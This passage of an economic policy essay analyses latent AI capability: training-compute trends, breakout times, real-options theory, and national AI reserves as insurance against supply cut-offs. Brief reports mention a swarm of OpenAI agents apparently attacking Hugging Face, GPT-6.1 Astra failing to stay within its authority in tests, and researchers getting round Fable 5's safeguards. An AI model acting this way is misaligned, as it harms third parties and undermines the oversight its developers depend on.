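MIRI's December 2025 analysis uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach that level, and fits a line to the decline. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement falls about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

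The MIRI figures are much higher partly because they measure catch-up, which is how little compute followers need to reach a level that others have already reached. Followers know that the level can be reached, can read about some of the methods, and can often train on the leader's answers. A latent actor would be in much the same position, so catch-up is the right thing to measure. But the trend lines depend on very few models, and Epoch AI's newsletter notes that the same approach has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. The newsletter's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, estimates about 3.5-fold, with a range of roughly 2 to 37.

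Later models can match earlier ones with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or two years on the illustrative cluster. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or eight days on the same cluster, and scores slightly higher on Epoch's general index of capability. The comparison exaggerates normal progress if xAI used its compute wastefully, and Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative. The difference is smaller for GPT-5, which used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, according to another speculative estimate. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores about two points lower.

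A country with few chips might not get the full benefit of progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some of the most important improvements save proportionally more compute in larger runs. According to Epoch AI's account of its experiments, replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer that most language models now use cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the conclusions about real models rely on a long extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers have favoured improvements of this kind because they expected to have more compute each year. If they faced a lasting limit on compute, for instance in a negotiated pause, they might find better ways to use small runs.

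### Larger frontier runs lengthen it

The wait gets longer each year for a country that wants to match the best model in the world. The table shows the wait with the 20,000 H100s after two years without buying more chips, assuming that today's leading run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the compute for such runs keeps growing 4.1-fold a year.

| Target in two years' time | Assumed yearly change in compute | Size of the run (FLOP) | Training time |
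|---|---|---|---|
| Today's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP model | 3 times less | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 8 days |
| The same | 6 times less | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| The same | 16 times less | 2.0 × 10²³ | 7 hours |
| The same | 60 times less | 1.4 × 10²² | 29 minutes |
| The frontier model of that date | 4.1 times more | 8.4 × 10²⁷ | 33 years |

It is unrealistic to expect to train a good model in 29 minutes, because the fastest estimates come from short periods and probably don't hold for two full years at every level of capability. But even at the slowest rate, training today's model would take less time than the country's meetings and would become a minor part of breakout time.

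The frontier figure is uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the wait would be about eight years, which is still too long to help in a crisis.

Ward-Jackson and McBride's "good enough" model might be somewhere between these targets, perhaps always a year behind the frontier. A fixed stock of chips isn't enough to keep even that position. If better algorithms let the same compute do 6 times as much each year, and the leaders also use 4.1 times as much compute, the leaders advance by a factor of almost 25 while the country advances by a factor of 6. On a logarithmic scale, the country moves at 56 per cent of the leaders' speed, so it falls about five months further behind each year. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, it falls nearly seven months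 further behind each year.

### Starting from published weights

Adapting an open-weight model is usually the quickest way to get a good one. In the 175-day example, this would let a country skip the 72 days of pre-training. It would probably also need less time to assemble chips, since the remaining work can begin on a much smaller cluster.

The method is attractive because published models aren't far behind the frontier. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with about three months in its October 2025 analysis. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's general index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the average holds, a published model would reach the level of today's frontier in about four months, sooner than a country that needed 175 days could build its own.

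The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, where the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind according to Epoch's October 2026 figures. The gap may matter less for ordinary office and software work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for.

Distillation can also reduce the compute needed to run a published model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer weights. Training it took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the original, according to Epoch AI. BERT was a small language model by current standards, so a modern system might lose more when distilled.

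A country can prepare for all this at little cost by downloading each important model when it appears and testing it on the work that matters most. But its engineers would get almost no practice at pre-training, a skill they would need if no published model was good enough.

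## The value of waiting, and how firms preserve it

Maintaining a reserve of 20,000 chips and a practised team costs about $400 million a year and produces no advanced model. Economists use real-options theory to judge when such spending makes sense. The theory treats the ability to invest later as an asset. It is named after financial options, which give the holder the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price.

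### A worked example

Suppose a firm can build an AI model for 100 units of money. The model will return 180 if it is useful and 40 if it isn't, with equal probability. The average return is 110, so building now gains 10 on average, which is enough to justify going ahead under an ordinary profit calculation.

Now suppose the firm can instead pay 10 to keep its chips, data and staff ready for a year, by which time it will know which case it is in. In the good case it builds and makes 80. In the bad case it builds nothing and avoids a loss of 60. On average it gains

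½ × (180 − 100) − 10 = 30

which is 20 more than it would gain by building at once. This only works because the firm can't get its 100 back after building. If it could sell a disappointing model for what it had spent, it would have nothing to fear from starting early.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the firm could learn something during the year that would change its decision. A firm that waits and then builds regardless of what it learned gains nothing, because the 10 it spent on waiting cancels the average profit. If the firm got only a forecast during the year, the forecast would have to be right more than about 71 per cent of the time for waiting to beat building now.

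Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable. If the possible returns were 200 and 20, the average would still be 110, but waiting would gain the firm 40. If they were 130 and 90, waiting would gain it only 5, and it should build immediately.

Delay can reduce the good return, because customers may sign with someone else or newer models may make this one less useful. If a year's delay reduces that return by a share *d*, waiting gains ½ × (180 × (1 − *d*) − 100) − 10, which falls to 10 when *d* is about 22 per cent. If *d* is any higher, the firm should build now. If the firm had to pay 10 a year in upkeep for three years before it learned anything, the advantage of waiting would be gone even if the delay did no other harm.

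### How long to hold out

The classic treatment is by McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, who studied a project whose value and cost both change unpredictably over time. For reasonable assumptions, they found that a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general account of investment on the same idea. In the simplest version of the model, the cost *I* is fixed, and the firm should invest only once the project's value reaches

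*V*\* = *I* × *β* / (*β* − 1)

where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √([(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²)

Here *r* is the interest rate, *σ* measures how widely the project's value swings in a year, and *δ* is the yearly income the firm gives up by waiting, as a share of that value. If *r* and *δ* are both 4 per cent and *σ* is 20 per cent, *β* is 2 and the firm should wait until the value is twice the cost. If *σ* is 40 per cent, the firm should wait until the value is about 3.7 times the cost.

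The value of a future AI model is very uncertain, which seems a strong reason to wait. But a firm also loses far more by waiting than it would with a mine or a factory, since a model can lose its lead within months. If *σ* stays at 40 per cent and *δ* rises to 50 per cent, the firm should invest once the value is only about 1.17 times the cost. Both figures are guesses for AI, so a developer can't use the formula to decide when to invest. It does explain how two people can agree that AI is highly uncertain and still disagree about whether to wait, since they may assume different values of *δ*.

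Some recent work applies the theory to AI. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, has an optional setting that makes its planner uncertain about how much work a given amount of compute will automate. This uncertainty can make investment more cautious and reduce the total. Tewari's *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding when to adopt AI. Besides deploying or waiting, a company can run a limited pilot, in which it learns to use the technology but earns nothing. Faster progress can make full deployment today less attractive if a system installed now would benefit little from later improvements. A pilot is better than simply waiting when the expected value of its lessons exceeds its cost.

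The same reasoning applies to a latent actor's rehearsals. If the team in the worked example learned enough from small training runs to raise the good return by a tenth, from 180 to 198, those runs would be worth up to 9, almost as much as the whole cost of keeping the option. But Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, deliberately leaves competition out of the model, and competition is the main reason to doubt that waiting is worthwhile in AI.

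### A rival may get there first

The worked example assumed that the opportunity would still be there a year later. Suppose instead that building now would secure the market, but that a rival might take all of it during a year's delay. Waiting is then better only if the chance of this is below 50 per cent. On those numbers, waiting could still be worthwhile despite a fair amount of competition, but the threshold would be much lower if waiting also reduced the return.

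Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998) argue in *Strategic Growth Options* that, in some markets, investing early can give a firm a capability that keeps competitors out or makes them settle for a smaller share. When this advantage is strong, greater uncertainty is a reason to invest early, because the early investor will get most of the benefit if the market turns out to be large. The economist Steven Grenadier showed in 2002 that competition can also reduce the value of waiting. With enough competitors in his model, firms invest at close to the point where they only break even.

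Competition doesn't always have this effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) describes a result by the economist Helen Weeds in which two rivals both hold back because the technology is so uncertain. Tan argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would be different.

In Tan's model, the first of two players to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

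leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A catastrophe costs both players the same amount, so its size, *D*, does not affect whether a player prefers to lead or follow. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). Suppose deployment costs 100 and has a one-half chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player 1,000, and the follower gets nothing. A player would rather lead than follow once *V* passes 200, although deployment has a positive expected return only above 1,200. If *V* is 600, the leader expects to lose 300 and the follower 500. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

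The follower loses 500 only if the other player goes ahead. If both held back, neither would lose anything, but Tan assumes that the race is already under way and compares only leading and following. Tan borrows the setting of real-options theory but leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research. The result is also sensitive to the follower's share. If the follower could expect 40 per cent, leading would be better only above 1,000. Published models lag the frontier by only a short time, which suggests that followers in today's market do get something, although this is weak evidence about a race to AGI.

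In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion by letting two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once either firm's model gets ahead of it, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when that risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. In a middle range, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

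As a rough illustration with made-up numbers, suppose racing raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of the race. If the firms start level with each other and with safety research, both do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing when racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5 per cent a year. They may still race if they are in the middle range.

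The size of the disaster matters in this model because one firm can hold back as part of an arrangement in which the other does too. But the model makes holding back easier than it is in practice, since a paused firm pays no upkeep and can resume instantly. Fudenberg and Koh do examine one practical obstacle, which is that firms may be able to hide new capabilities until they deploy them. A firm that cheats can then build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

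### Microsoft

Microsoft has given the clearest public account of the advantages of waiting. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said in an April 2025 interview carried by NBC San Diego that the company's strategy was to "play a very tight second". He said that building models three to six months behind the frontier cost less and let the company concentrate on particular uses.

This is the fast follower's argument, and its benefit is mostly lower cost rather than the value of keeping an option open. Microsoft expected to build the models anyway, and they got cheaper while it waited. A firm can get both benefits at once. If the cost of building in the worked example halved during the year, the gain from waiting would rise from 30 to 55.

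The agreement with OpenAI that Microsoft (2025) announced that October gave Microsoft a real option. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, it would face compute limits, but these were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI, so it would have something to sell if it chose not to build its own frontier model.

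Microsoft's rights gave it a reason to develop its own expertise. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest, while its rights to model weights and the code for adapting models did not have that deadline. Without that expertise, Microsoft could end up with very good models but too little knowledge of how to make the next one.

Microsoft began using its new freedom almost immediately. In November, Suleyman described the arrangement to Fortune (2025) as a "best-of-both environment" and announced a superintelligence team. By April 2026 he was aiming for state-of-the-art models by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). Yet a day after that interview appeared, *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted him on the "enormous advantage" of being just behind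 the frontier.

Microsoft's models are better evidence of its strategy than an executive's interviews, since a company can describe its position as patient or ambitious as it suits. Suleyman discussed seven new models at Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026), and later told Semafor that the company had matched the state of the art of a few months earlier. By then Microsoft was following the frontier with its own models, and only its ability to build frontier models remained latent. It could still fall back on its licence, because the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) published in April kept the licence until 2032, though it was no longer exclusive.

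### Cursor

Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, shows why a buyer might pay for an alternative it hopes not to need. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

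The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days. In the illustrative timetable for a well-prepared country, building a model from scratch takes 175 days and adapting a published one takes about 103. A customer that began either project on the day it received such a notice would not finish in time, so it would need to have done some of the work beforehand.

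Cursor had working substitutes, not just a latent ability to build one. SpaceX told Fortune (2026) in June that its AI division had spent months training a model jointly with Cursor. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers would also have been able to connect OpenAI's existing models through their own accounts.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access past the November deadline, then agreed on 2 December to keep supplying the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on the use of its models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the new deal includes Astra, OpenAI's most advanced line. OpenAI has not explained its change of mind, so it is unclear whether having alternatives helped SpaceX get better terms. Clubic's *OpenAI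 fait volte-face* relays other guesses, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing on the stock market and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

### Pauses and shelved releases

OpenAI delayed some of its training in August 2026 after concluding that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face the month before. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. During the hold, OpenAI was latent for whatever capabilities the run would add, since it could have started the run but had not. The episode is decent evidence that a leading developer can delay a large run for a few weeks and then go ahead, but it is almost no evidence about a halt of several years.

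In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version before later stages of training, so that it could train it further. It may thus have preserved the option to build a better-behaved successor without repeating the pre-training. OpenAI was not latent for GPT-6.1 itself, which it had already built.

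In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The change closely fits the theory of pre-emption. A developer far ahead can stop for six months and still be first, but one barely ahead may lose its place. If other developers reason the same way, the firms in a close race will all find waiting too risky, even if they would all prefer to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for firms to pace frontier AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival firms soon supported him.

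### An option or a delay

A firm that stops work may be keeping an option or may just be late, and outsiders may be unable to tell which for months. Tewari cites a test from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who warned that a series of decisions is not automatically a real option. The holder needs a credible right to invest later, a limit on what it can lose, and a meaningful decision to make then. AI developers usually meet the first condition and often the second. The third is harder to establish, because a firm may intend to build whatever happens, in which case it has only changed its schedule.

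The most useful evidence would be a condition that the firm wrote down before it stopped, along with what it would do if the condition were not met. "We will resume when the model passes these tests, and otherwise abandon it" describes an option, whereas a new release date describes a delay. Budgets would also help, because keeping an option costs money. A firm that was keeping one would probably leave some of the team on the project and have a way to get the chips back. If it has moved everyone elsewhere and let the data go stale, it has probably given up the project, even if it still has the weights.

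On the public record, OpenAI's August hold looks more like a delay than a real option. The run went ahead within weeks, and OpenAI had presented it as planned work. But one restart doesn't settle the question, because a firm with a real option would also build after good news. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether OpenAI had set a result that would have made it cancel the run, or seeing what it did over several such holds. If every hold ended in a restart regardless of what the tests found, the holds were delays.

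GPT-6.1 Astra may be a better test because its first results were bad. If OpenAI sets a standard for the retained base model and drops the model when further training fails to meet it, the company will have used its option to abandon the project. But if OpenAI keeps training until it has a version fit to release and gives that the next version number, the October launch was only late.

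## Insurance for states that buy their AI abroad

A government can also keep the ability to build an AI model as insurance against losing the models its country buys from abroad. It pays for chips and engineers every year and benefits only if the foreign supply stops. Unlike the firm in the worked example, which waited because good news might lead it to build, the government hopes it will never have to build.

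The case for the insurance rests on five premises. A foreign supplier, or the supplier's government, might cut off or degrade access to the best models. The country would lose a great deal if that happened. A sub-frontier model of its own would prevent much of the loss, and the country could have that model in use well before access returned. Finally, staying ready costs less than building at the frontier.

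### What the insurance is worth

The most a country should pay each year is

*p* × *D* × *q* × (1 − *L*/*T*)

where *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *D* is the loss if nothing replaces the supply, *q* is the share of the supply's value that a replacement restores, *L* is breakout time and *T* is the length of the cut-off. The term in brackets is the share of the cut-off during which the replacement is running. If *L* is longer than *T*, the replacement arrives too late and the insurance is worth nothing.

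Suppose the yearly chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent and the loss would be €200 billion, so the expected loss is €10 billion a year. A replacement that restores half would save €5 billion a year if it were available from the first day. If breakout takes 6 months and the cut-off lasts 24 months, the replacement misses the first quarter of the cut-off, so the country should pay at most €3.75 billion a year.

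These inputs are illustrations, not estimates. The table changes them one at a time, except that it changes the loss along with the length of the cut-off, since a shorter cut-off does less damage.

| Change to the example | Worth paying each year (€ billion) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 |
| Yearly chance of 1 per cent | 0.75 |
| Yearly chance of 20 per cent | 15 |
| Replacement restores a quarter | 1.9 |
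| Breakout time of 3 months | 4.4 |
| Breakout time of 12 months | 2.5 |
| Cut-off of 36 months, loss of €300 billion | 6.25 |
| Cut-off of 12 months, loss of €100 billion | 1.25 |
| Cut-off of 6 months, loss of €50 billion | 0 |

The length of the cut-off matters most, because it changes both the damage and the share of it that the replacement can prevent. Halving the cut-off reduces the value of the insurance by two-thirds, while halving breakout time raises it by only a sixth. The value also rises in proportion to the yearly chance of a cut-off, so moving from 1 to 20 per cent multiplies it by 20, but that chance is much harder to guess.

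The two inputs also have to describe the same event. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a cut-off each year, but only one in ten lasts two years and the rest end within weeks, the insurance is worth about €375 million a year. That is barely more than the roughly €340 million a year that the reserve of 20,000 chips and a practised team costs.

### Cut-offs so far

The clearest case is the June 2026 order that made Anthropic switch off its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

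The government lifted the controls after 18 days, too soon for a newly built or adapted model to have helped. The loss was also limited because customers could go back to an older Anthropic model or use a competitor's.

The government was reacting to a safety report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) therefore argues that Europeans have drawn the wrong lesson. He sees the order as a knee-jerk use of the only tool available, and points out that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive options than stopping its most profitable companies from selling.

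This is a good reason to doubt that Washington would deliberately cut off an ally for two years. But insurance also covers accidents, and in June allied countries lost access because of a dispute that did not involve them. Accidental cut-offs are probably short, since the supplier wants its customers back. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the Amazon technique and was selling Fable 5 again within three weeks. Counting accidents therefore raises the yearly chance of a cut-off but lowers its likely length.

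A state can go without access for much longer if the supplier never grants it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and is meant for cyber defence. In July, The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reported that Mythos 5 was still restricted to a handful of trusted American organisations and vetted partners. The European Commission was still trying to get it and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by NATO's July summit in Ankara, Washington was deciding which allies could use the most capable cyber models.

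A latent capability would not help much here either. Governments want Mythos for the hardest security work, which is where a sub-frontier model is weakest. In the known cases, either the disruption was too short for a replacement to arrive or a replacement could not have matched the model. A latent capability insures against a long loss of general access, which no American ally has yet suffered.

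That record is too short to be very reassuring. Chatbots based on these models have been in wide use for about four years. If the yearly chance of a long cut-off were 5 per cent, the chance of going four years without one would be 81 per cent. If the yearly chance were 20 per cent, it would still be 41 per cent.

American officials have also declined to promise access. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, asked first for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and came home without even an informal assurance. Chip rules have also changed quickly. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025 and later reversed the decision.

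A supplier can also harm its customers without cutting them off. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about middle powers (sizeable economies that can't match the United States or China in AI), describes two milder risks. The exporter might raise prices once customers depend on it, or it might ration supply because it wants its chips for training or for customers at home. Being able to train a model helps little against rationing, because a country would still need chips to run it. If the country has enough chips, it may be able to negotiate for the foreign model to run on them.

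### How much a lesser model would replace

A loss of €200 billion over two years is roughly half a per cent of the EU's output over that period. That figure could be far too high for today, when a firm that loses its AI tools can often go back to working as it did a few years ago, but too low once hospitals and tax offices have reorganised themselves around AI.

Ward-Jackson and McBride object that Luis Garicano's adoption-first policy leaves Europe without a fallback. But adoption also creates most of the loss that a fallback would insure against. A country that hardly uses AI would lose little from a cut-off, so it would be odd to set up a fallback first and neglect adoption. If Garicano's policy succeeds, the case for a fallback gets stronger each year.

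Leicht argues that middle powers need the best AI, not just good AI. Firms with slightly worse systems may lose their markets to rivals, and governments may be unable to keep up with the volume of AI-written filings and legal challenges. He expects attackers to have nearly the best models, either stolen or openly published. If he is right, a cut-off would cause a very large loss, but a sub-frontier replacement would restore less of it, because the country would still be behind its competitors. That would weaken the case for insurance, which depends on the loss being large without AI and fairly small with second-rate AI.

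The evidence for that depends on the task. Anthropic checked the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could also produce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the leaked ability was ordinary, but the result suggests that a lesser model can do much routine security work. Kimi K3's results in the British and American test on Chrome suggest that it can't do the hardest part.

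Another problem with *q* is that the formula compares a country that has a replacement with one that has nothing, but an unprepared country could still download a published model and rent some chips. If that would restore 40 per cent of the value and a prepared reserve would restore 50 per cent, the reserve adds only 10 percentage points. Its worth then falls from €3.75 billion a year to €0.75 billion, assuming both take equally long to set up.

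The difference would be larger if developers stopped publishing good models, and a recent Chinese proposal might lead to that. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the proposal covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, models with at least 2 trillion weights, and models in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. It finds that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training limit, but four had passed the size limit, including Kimi K3.

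The draft exempts weights that are already public, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences. Chinese developers might therefore keep publishing much as before. But officials could stop them, and a country relying on their models would then have to worry about two foreign governments.

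### What governments have built

South Korea has probably come closest to a working national reserve. In June 2025 it announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI, according to Chatham House. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project supports several groups of companies and makes them compete. One group produced SK Telecom's A.X K1. Four Korean models from the first half of 2026 joined Epoch AI's list of notable models, according to a South Korean science ministry report cited by Brookings. The ministry counts eight such models from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. The Korean models are still not as good as the best from either country.

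Japan's newest project, Noetra, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and is developing models for robots and factories. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips would be larger than the 20,000-chip reserve and use a much newer design. The cluster would remain exposed to US jurisdiction, as Brookings notes, and that exposure matters most before the chips arrive.

Europe already has about as many chips as the reserve would need. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany in 2025, contains roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. Scientists use it for climate models and other research, so a government would have to interrupt their work to use it for an emergency training run.

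The EU's larger plans have moved slowly. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" (very large AI data centres). On 30 July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion expected from private investors. Getting from the announcement to the tender took nearly 18 months, and nobody had yet built anything. The EU would presumably move faster in an emergency. But if a European coalition took 18 months to agree to start building, instead of the 30 days in the earlier timetable, breakout time would rise to about 23 months. The insurance in the main example would then be worth less than €0.3 billion a year.

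Canada has put its money mainly into computing power. Its government set aside C$2 billion in 2024, with up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to support commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help firms pay for compute. Canada also has Cohere, a company that trains its own models. Canada therefore has both the chips and the team, but they form a reserve only if the developer can use a public supercomputer when it needs one.

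Singapore's SEA-LION is much smaller. It began as part of a S$70 million national programme. The team trained the first large version, which had about 7 billion weights, from scratch in about three weeks on 256 older Nvidia chips. The 20,000 H100s could complete the same run in roughly an hour and a half. Later versions adapt published models to South-East Asian languages, which gives Singapore better models for less money.

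Governments give reasons for these programmes that include economic growth, local languages and research. None of these requires a rule for emergency use, so the existence of a programme is no evidence that its government has one. To count as insurance of the kind Ward-Jackson and McBride want, a programme would need a written rule for when to take the chips back from their usual users, and officials would need to have rehearsed doing so and timed it. A government could publish the rule and the date of the last rehearsal without revealing much that others could use.

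Any of these governments would also need chips to run the replacement. If H100s were suitable, 20,000 of them could run about 310 copies of Kimi K3 at the 64 chips per copy its developer recommends, or one copy for every 1.4 million people in the EU. Each copy can serve many users at once, but probably not enough to restore half of what an economy gets from foreign AI. The €340 million reserve is therefore only part of the cost. The rest depends on how many of the extra chips would have paying users in ordinary years.

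### Alternatives to a reserve

Many of the rival proposals try to make a cut-off less likely. Leicht wants middle powers to import frontier AI under long-term agreements he calls "compute for access". The country provides or pays for data centres, and in return the foreign developer guarantees access for the country's government and sets terms for its firms. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute takes a similar view in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He would back the contracts with credible threats over trade.

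Contracts like these should work reasonably well against price rises and rationing. They are weaker against an order like the one in June, which Anthropic had to obey whatever it had promised its customers. Leicht accepts that nobody can remove this risk completely, so he also proposes secure data centres for national security work and a sub-frontier developer in a close ally, with Mistral as a possible joint fallback for Europe. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose something similar, but Leicht's fallback would be an existing company with models already in use. It would need little or no breakout time, so it would also help in a cut-off of a few weeks.

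Other researchers quoted by The Decoder doubt that Europe can rely on one company. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Mistral has "fallen far behind". Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers, because commercial developers may stop publishing their weights.

Leicht's main worry about national champions is their effect on policy in ordinary years. Ministers who have paid for a domestic model may force public bodies to use it, or put off negotiating for a better one because the domestic project is supposedly going well. The formula leaves this cost out, and it could be large. In the main example, AI is worth €100 billion a year to the country. If protecting the fallback made the AI people use every day 4 per cent less valuable, the country would lose €4 billion a year, which is more than the insurance is worth.

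Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four routes, which affect different parts of the calculation:

- A country can specialise in something the superpowers need, as the Netherlands does with chip-making machines, so that they have a reason not to cut it off.
- It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States, in return for better access. This lowers the risk only while the relationship lasts.
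- It can share costs and computing power with its neighbours, which makes a reserve cheaper for each of them and makes any one of them harder to isolate.
- It can hedge by buying from several suppliers. Chatham House advises countries on this route to reserve funds and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance, which would shorten the wait after a cut-off.

Brookings also proposes that middle powers share large training runs and computing sites while each keeps control of its own applications. It argues that separate national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to change the strategic balance when five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026. This is a strong argument against trying to compete, but a weaker one against buying insurance, because a fallback only needs to be good enough for the tasks that matter. Pooling would still save money,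 since four allies could split the cost of one reserve instead of each paying for its own.

The most ambitious alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, or roughly €107 billion a year, and thinks the project probably won't happen. Even if the model made up the whole loss from the first day of a cut-off, the insurance formula would justify spending only €10 billion a year on the original inputs. To justify the full cost with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a cut-off, the loss would have to be about €2.1 trillion. Someone who expects the leading AI powers to be able to dictate terms to everyone else might find that figure reasonable. The project might also earn money in ordinary years, which the formula doesn't include.

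The United States might also object to a joint project. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department tells countries that they cannot belong to Pax Silica and also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was probably aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether it was ever sent. But Brookings thinks the United States might respond to an independent coalition by, for example, putting conditions on chip exports.

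If so, building a reserve could make a cut-off more likely. In the main example, the chance of a cut-off is 5 per cent a year, and the expected loss is €10 billion a year without a reserve and €6.25 billion with one. If building the reserve raised that chance above 8 per cent, the country would be worse off than without it, even before paying for the chips.

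## Bargaining, deterrence and the risk of being attacked

Besides having a fallback, a government that keeps the ability to build an AI model might hope that other countries will make concessions to stop it from building one, or take more care not to provoke it. Countries able to build nuclear weapons have sometimes gained both, but in a few cases their enemies bombed them instead.

### Threatening to build a bomb

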